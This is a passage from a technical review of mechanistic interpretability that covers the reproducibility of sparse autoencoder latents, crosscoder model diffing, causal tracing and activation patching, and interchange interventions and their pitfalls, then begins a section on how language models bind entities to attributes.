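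This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are partly combinations of latents from narrow ones. The evidence that they are entirely such combinations is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. Decomposing a direction also does not establish that the model computes with the parts.

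### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose held the width fixed as well. They trained their dictionaries on the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. Under the two-matching rule described earlier, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight, and the fitted trend in this share levelled off above zero.

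Many unmatched latents had poor descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it identifies text that activates the latent, compared with an average of 0.72. The matching paired this latent with one that responds to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss a latent that is easy to interpret.

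The reproducibility of a dictionary depends heavily on how it enforces sparsity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, then compared other types of dictionary. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table gives some of their results, with the share of activation variance each dictionary reconstructs. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

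| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 dictionaries were the most reproducible but the least accurate. JumpReLU was as accurate as the last TopK dictionary with about a third as many unstable latents, so better reconstruction does not have to reduce stability as much as it did with TopK. Longer training helped, but in the main TopK setting the share of unstable latents levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

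Latents can agree closely across seeds and still be wrong. The L1 penalty favours absorbing and composed latents in every run, so all the dictionaries may contain the same mistakes. Stability does depend on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply. Automatically written descriptions of those latents could still score well, so checking whether a latent is stable requires a second training run, even when its description is convincing.

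Reproducibility can collapse when too many latents are active. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents at each setting on Pythia-70M. With $k = 64$ active latents, 64% of latents had a match in both other dictionaries, compared with 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. This model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents are hardly a sparse description. Most latents at $k = 256$ rarely fired, and only about 16% of those that fired regularly were stable.

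Lim and colleagues also found a way to predict stability from a single run. They measured how crowded a latent's surroundings are by its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one had more crowded surroundings 82% of the time, but fired more often only 61% of the time. The researchers had expected isolated latents to recur more, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternatives.

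A latent in a crowded region might also pass the threshold by matching the wrong neighbour. They compared activations to rule this out. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, and at most 0.03 for second-best matches. Near-duplicates within a dictionary were rare at every $k$, so the crowding does not come from many copies of one latent.

### Different axes in the same space

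In GPT-2, unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also respond more often to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency, removing the unstable ones did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction.

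Their explanation is that dictionaries trained with different seeds cover the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and the dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time. A given latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, but the space these latents covered was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

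The unstable latents of GPT-2 behave somewhat like this. The main directions of the space they span in one dictionary also fit the unstable latents of another. But that space is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents, so we can infer little about any particular latent from the overlap. Still, the overlap shows how two dictionaries could represent the same information with no duplicates between them.

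### Changing the amount of data

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. At 25 million, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's, but the individual latents were not. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same reference latent, and "shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

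| Dictionary | Measure | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Same partner | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| BatchTopK | Shared | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | Same partner | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| ReLU | Shared | 28% | 41% | 47% |

The weaker measure can pair latents with different meanings. In one pair with moderate cosines, the latent from the small run responds to medical terms and its partner responds to mathematics and code. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. The runs therefore probably shared a random seed, in which case some of the agreement comes from the common starting weights.

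They also prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that this dictionary is unique, up to the order of its latents. Since this already assumes a fixed list, the proof can't support the idea that there is one.

### The case for a fixed list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive uniqueness from more basic assumptions. They suppose that a model builds every activation from $M$ fixed directions $a_i$, with non-negative strengths $z_i(x)$, of which at most $K$ are nonzero on any input:

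$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i .$$

They call the $z_i$ atomic features. The directions must differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. Formally, there is a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 such that $\lVert Av\rVert \geq \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where the columns of $A$ are the $a_i$. Applying this bound to the difference between two columns shows that their cosine is at most $1-\gamma^2$. Any rival dictionary must meet the same kind of condition, so the theory excludes exact duplicates by assumption.

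The first theorem covers rival dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly, and it assumes that any $K$ features can occur together with freely varying strengths. On some inputs, such a rival needs at least $K$ active latents, or at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ latents in total. A rival with the same $M$ and $K$ as the atomic dictionary is the atomic dictionary with its latents in a different order.

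The case $K = 2$ shows why composed latents fail here. Two features with independent strengths fill part of a plane, but a dictionary that activates one latent at a time covers only lines, and no finite number of lines fills that part of the plane. A "blue square" latent can replace "blue" and "square" only if their strengths keep a fixed ratio, as in the earlier example, where both were always 1. Independence is a strong assumption, because some features exclude each other, as when a word starts with S and so can't start with T.

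The second theorem deals with dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents, the right $K$ and a nearly optimal loss recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. Since $T(m)$ shrinks as $m$ grows, wider dictionaries recover more of the list, starting with the most common features. Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with a word for "sidewalk and tree". It saves a word when both are present, but describing a tree on its own then takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk. For this to matter, each feature must occur without any given other feature reasonably often.

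The guarantee is weak in practice. If $p_i$ falls with the square of a feature's rank, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the number of features covered is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. With $C = 1$, the guarantee covers 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

A third theorem covers parent and child features, whose directions are no longer unique. With subscripts $p$ for parent and $c$ for child,

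$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

for any $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero or positive, both latents still fire on the correct inputs, and this firing pattern is what the theorem guarantees for sufficiently common families.

Absorption corresponds to negative $\lambda$. At $\lambda = -1$, the parent latent's activation is $z_p - z_c$, which is zero when the two features are equally strong. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child can be stronger than the parent, which would require a negative activation. In the earlier toy model of absorption, both features always had strength 1. The two results are therefore mathematically compatible, but we don't yet know which assumption about feature strengths fits real models.

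### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072.

The theory predicts that many latents of a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries of width 4,096, 73% of Gemini's latents and 69% of Nemotron's had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching by correlated activations instead gave 60% and 66%.

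Dictionaries trained on different data should also overlap. Across pairs of five training sets, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them, 26–59% of latents matched. By comparison, at most 15% of the same datasets' principal components (their directions of greatest variance) matched, and the median was 1%. Similar data alone therefore doesn't explain the overlap between dictionaries.

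Finally, wide enough dictionaries should have latents for both parent and child concepts. The researchers tested this with labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and found the best average detection scores at the two largest widths. Some parent latents disappeared at middle widths and then returned. At width 512, the Gemini latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the "ab" cases. At width 2,048 it fired on only 24% of them, while separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included part of the "a" direction. At width 131,072 the figure returned to 95%.

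The number of active latents also rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest, so width may not explain why the latent came back. When the researchers allowed 128 active latents at every width, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from a sparsity limit that is too strict.

### How far the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the direction of the comparison. About 70% of the 4,096 latents persist, but these roughly 2,900 latents would make up only 2% of the largest dictionary. Almost all of a small dictionary's latents can reappear in a large dictionary even when most of the large dictionary's latents are new. The stitching results are compatible with this.

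Leask and colleagues describe latents of a wide dictionary as sums of narrow-dictionary latents. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing narrow-dictionary latents as sums of latents from their widest dictionary. For example, one of their narrow latents combines the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers, which have separate latents in the widest dictionary. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither identifies the parts the model itself uses.

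Latents can pass the match threshold and still differ in important ways. The "a" latent at width 2,048 has a coefficient of 0.92 on the direction of the widest dictionary's "a" latent, so it easily counts as persistent by direction, but it misses three quarters of the "ab" cases. The persistence rate for directions can therefore be high even when absorption is widespread, and the lower rates for activations are more informative.

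Sparsity is a more serious point of conflict. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching study averaged between 35 and 44 active latents at every width. If that is too few, the theory of atomic features predicts composed latents, and allowing more active latents should fix the problem. But in TopK dictionaries for language models, allowing more made latents less reproducible. If the correct number for GPT-2 were between 32 and 80, one might expect reproducibility to peak in that range, but it fell throughout as the number increased.

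Both sides find that common latents recur more than rare ones, as the second theorem predicts. However, Paulo and Belrose found a fair number of unmatched latents that fired more often than latents shared by all nine seeds. All the evidence for a fixed list comes from embedding models, while most of the evidence against it comes from activations inside generative models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, it is reasonable to treat a core of common latents as reproducible enough to count duplicates against. For the many rarer latents, the number of duplicates depends on the dictionary's width, sparsity and seed.

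### Repeats across layers

Layers are a more predictable source of duplicates because features persist in the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of two features that are present in five successive layers and combine into another feature from the third layer onwards. Separate dictionaries for each layer would need $5 + 5 + 3 = 13$ latents for these three features, and a circuit diagram would need many arrows just to show that each feature persists.

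A crosscoder can represent them with three latents. It adds up contributions from every layer's activation $a^l$ to compute one set of latent activations,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big),$$

and reconstructs each layer with separate decoder directions $d_i^l$. The sparsity penalty is $\sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l\rVert$. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents, which suggests that the separate dictionaries contained a lot of repetition. Reaching the same loss took about twice the training compute.

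The decoder direction of a crosscoder latent often changed considerably from layer to layer, even where it remained strong. Searching the next layer for the same direction would therefore miss some features that recur there. The search can also find too many matches if the dictionaries started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope used the same random seed, so matches between its layers may partly reflect the shared seed. Crosscoders avoid the matching step, but a decoder that spans many layers does not prove that the feature does too, because *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers usually drive a latent.

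### One concept listed as two

A crosscoder can also read the same layer of two models, such as a base model and the chat model trained from it. Each latent then has one decoder direction per model. If the base model's direction has length zero, the latent is "chat-only" and seems to represent something that the chat training added. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

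Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such latents are not exclusive. They identify two ways in which the L1 penalty makes latents falsely appear exclusive. In complete shrinkage, a concept is present but weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its base direction to zero. In latent decoupling, other latents represent the base model's version of the concept.

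The simplest form of decoupling produces a pair of duplicates. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared latent with two decoder directions of length 1 has a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together have the same combined penalty, $1 + 1 = 2$, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1. A BatchTopK crosscoder discourages such pairs because it limits the number of active latents, and each pair uses two instead of one.

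To detect false chat-only latents, the researchers took each latent's contribution to the chat model and looked for the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

They divided this by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on separate parts of the base activation distinguishes the two causes. A high ratio for the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructed part indicates decoupling.

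On Gemma 2 2B, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. When equal numbers of latents from each were compared, the BatchTopK crosscoder had more genuinely chat-specific ones at every cut-off.

A causal test supported the result. The researchers added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the modified activations through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions still differed from the chat model's. They split the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents, as ranked by decoder lengths, in half. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking by decoder lengths did not identify the more important half, but ranking by the new ratios did.

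The BatchTopK latents include one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request. Even for these, Minder and colleagues can't tell whether chat training created a new concept or made an existing one fire in new situations.

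## Causal tracing and activation patching

Comparing dictionaries can show that a latent recurs, but not that the model uses what the latent represents. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. They have found most known circuits in language models this way, including those for entity tracking.

### Three runs of one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

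1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer. The noise is scaled to three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back the clean value of one state, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute from the mixture.

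Let $m$ be a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. Meng and colleagues used the answer's probability. They call $m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$ the total effect and $m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$ the indirect effect of the restored state. Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction restored:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

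Another common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The fraction restored is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 1/2$. The fractions for different states need not add up to 1, because two states on the same path can carry the same information.

Across 1,000 facts, corrupting the subject lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in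 the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Restoring, corrupting and the choice of replacement

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

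The two tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing, as with duplicate latents, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one removes the answer, and restoring only one doesn't help. Corrupting components one at a time will therefore miss duplicates, and restoring them one at a time will miss components that work together.

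The restored state is also sufficient only in combination with everything that the corruption left intact. Noise on "The Space Needle" doesn't affect the words "is in downtown", so this trace can't show where the model computes that the answer should be a city.

Besides noise, researchers use three kinds of replacement value:

- **Zero** removes the component's whole output, including any constant part that later layers rely on. The result may be unlike anything the model normally computes.
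- **The mean** over many prompts keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to this prompt, though no real prompt may produce that average.
- **A resampled value** comes from another prompt, so it is realistic, but it tests only what differs between the two prompts. Replacing the Space Needle with the Colosseum won't reveal how the model recognises a landmark, since both are landmarks.

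Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's score depends on both the prompt and its corrupted counterpart. Changing either one can therefore change which components seem to matter and which circuit a search returns.

### Patching a single connection

Patching a head changes the input of every later component that reads its output. Path patching changes the input of only one. This is possible because components read from the residual stream, which is a sum. To patch the connection from component A to component B, researchers replace A's contribution in B's input and leave all other inputs alone:

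$$\text{input}_B' = \text{input}_B - a_{\text{clean}} + a_{\text{corrupted}}$$

To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's last token as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. They saw no such pattern when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. The early states therefore seem to help mainly by giving the middle MLPs the right input. This test is stronger evidence for the MLPs' role than the size of their effects alone.

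Testing every connection exactly is expensive. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, with each attention head split into four nodes. By the estimate of Méloux and colleagues, exact scores take two runs per connection and prompt, so 100 prompts would take about 16 million runs. An automated search called ACDC does use real patching, removing the connections with the smallest measured effects step by step. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects instead:

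$$m(a_{\text{corrupted}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla m(a_{\text{clean}})$$

One gradient calculation gives the slopes for all connections. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose $m = \min(a, 1)$, with a clean activation of 3 and a corrupted one of 0. The true effect is −1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

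Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over steps between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 over the last third of the way from 3 to 0, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$. Another version changes the model's input in steps instead of the activation. Makou and colleagues report that this version had the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit searches. These methods still add estimation error, so when a conclusion depends on a few connections, it is better to patch those exactly.

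### Interchange interventions

A patching effect shows that a component affects the output, but not what the component represents. An interchange intervention tests a specific hypothesis about what it represents by copying its activation from one prompt into another, using a pair of prompts for which the hypothesis predicts a particular new output.

Indirect object identification is a standard task for activation patching. In one prompt, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". One hypothesis is that the model first computes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then answers with the other name. A second prompt can test whether a given location in the model stores that position. In this prompt, Anna and Tom go to the store and Anna gives the milk, so the repeated name comes first.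 The location's activation from this prompt is inserted into the run on the original prompt. The model should then answer "John" if the location stores the position, or "Tom" if it stores the answer itself.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which the model's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) treats a score of 100% as showing that the hypothesis describes the model faithfully under the interventions performed. But the score needs a baseline. If half the pairs have the repeated name in the same position, the hypothesis predicts no change for those pairs, so intervening on an irrelevant location could score about 50%.

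A variable may occupy only part of a component's activation. Distributed alignment search looks for that part by gradient descent. In the simplest case it learns a direction $v$ of length one and exchanges only the activation's component along it:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on the two prompts. Training adjusts $v$ to make the patched outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible.

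Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 for a direction representing the position of the repeated name, and found one with an accuracy of about 70%. When they searched each attention head of that layer separately, every head scored 0%. Leaving head 6 or head 10 out of the combined activation lowered the score the most, but those two heads together scored below 20%. A score of zero for one component can therefore mean that several components share the signal.

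### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by editing the model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix of one MLP so that the vector for a subject produces a new output. For example, it can make the model give Paris as the location of the Space Needle. On one test set, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited facts. This success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

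If causal tracing locates where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they compared the fraction restored at a layer with the success of an edit there, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

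At layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Over the nine layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason to doubt the ROME result is that average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised subject, which is the task most like tracing.

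They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the information is during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override it. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact was in the edited layer. Tracing can still help with editing, because it also identified the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

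Some later researchers still used tracing to choose which layer to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of editing in a two-layer toy model, targeted the first MLP because it had the higher tracing scores. Other researchers investigated why edits succeed in layers with low tracing scores.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a direction can change the output as predicted even if the model does not normally use that direction. This can happen even in two dimensions.

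Suppose a component's activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B. Later layers ignore the first number and respond only to the second, which is 0 on both prompts. The first direction is therefore disconnected: it distinguishes the prompts but has no effect. The second is dormant: it could affect the output but doesn't vary. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of the two activations are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

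$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the output changes. Patching from B into A gives $(0, -1)$ and moves the output in the opposite direction, as it would if the diagonal represented the difference between the prompts. But replacing B's whole activation with A's gives $(1, 0)$, which has no effect on the output.

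MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of an MLP reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction encoding the position of the repeated name in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier circuit analysis had found unimportant for the task. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. If a patch removed more than 100% of the difference, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

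| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction passes both checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later layers, so "disconnected" there means not read by the three main heads that retrieve the name. A bypass is also less likely in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers write at that token passes through it.

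The same mechanism could explain the editing results. A ROME edit has nearly the same effect as intervening on one direction of the MLP's activation. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the success score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and the third unit appears to carry the signal. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the third unit gives an output of 5, but so does patching along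 the supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$.

Wu and colleagues split the third unit's direction $(0, 0, 1)$ into a disconnected part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a remainder $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with only the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that everyone considers genuine would fail the test. The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. They write that rescaling it would make the discrepancy larger, but at length one the output is exactly 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer's axes swaps the two directions' roles.

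In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They think an accuracy of 4.2% looks like a failure to find anything, and the logit measure can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, about half the logit difference disappears, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely switches the answer when several contribute to it. The attention heads that scored 0% individually in Wu and colleagues' own experiment support that point.

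Wu and colleagues' criticism of Makelov and colleagues' separate experiment on factual recall is stronger. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained this way may simply produce the second prompt's answer, and it might not work for any other fact.

Both groups agree that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to the name task, but they disagree about what to conclude when a direction inside it still has an effect. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in one MLP after another. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain by learned signals. Either way, the effect doesn't show that the trained model uses the MLP for this task.

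### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace, so it only rotates the axes before exchanging values. If a model represents the variable along a curved surface, a rotation may not isolate it. A more general method applies an invertible non-linear function (called an alignment map), exchanges some of the resulting numbers, and then applies the inverse.

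Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, some unrestricted alignment map gives a perfect match between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, so the test cannot distinguish between those algorithms. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different activation in each layer, and that each layer has some activation leading to each possible output. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can treat every case separately. After an exchange, the map's inverse can send the result to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

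The researchers also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the name task, the maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In the largest model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely and approached 100% only once it was fully trained. Linear maps still aren't completely reliable, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

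The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. When the training and test prompts had no names in common, the non-linear map's accuracy was low. Testing on new names and on a randomly initialised copy of the model can therefore expose some false matches. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers in neuroscience and deep learning have questioned the assumption of linearity. It adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. The ring of months described earlier is not a counterexample, because it lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate.

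Linear maps can still connect directions that are separate in the model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false rule that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A model may have one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that controls the choice between "is" and "are". A linear map can link the two, so that swapping the gender signal changes the verb. The model normally uses the verb direction, unlike the dormant direction in the subspace illusion.

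They found such false features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the gender example, the model's ordinary answers already contradict the rule, because the model doesn't follow "the woman" with "are". A false rule consistent with them would be harder to catch.

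## How language models link entities to their attributes

Suppose a user tells a language model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in the prompt. Researchers have used interventions to find out how models represent this kind of link, called a binding, starting with prompts in which the facts don't change after they are first described. They first found a signal for the order in which the pairs appear, and later found two more signals that can carry the same link.

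### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a binding ID. With numbering from 0, the activations at "Bob" would contain the name and tag 1, and those at "Thailand" would contain the country and tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching tag. They also proposed that the model simply adds the tag as a vector:

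$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

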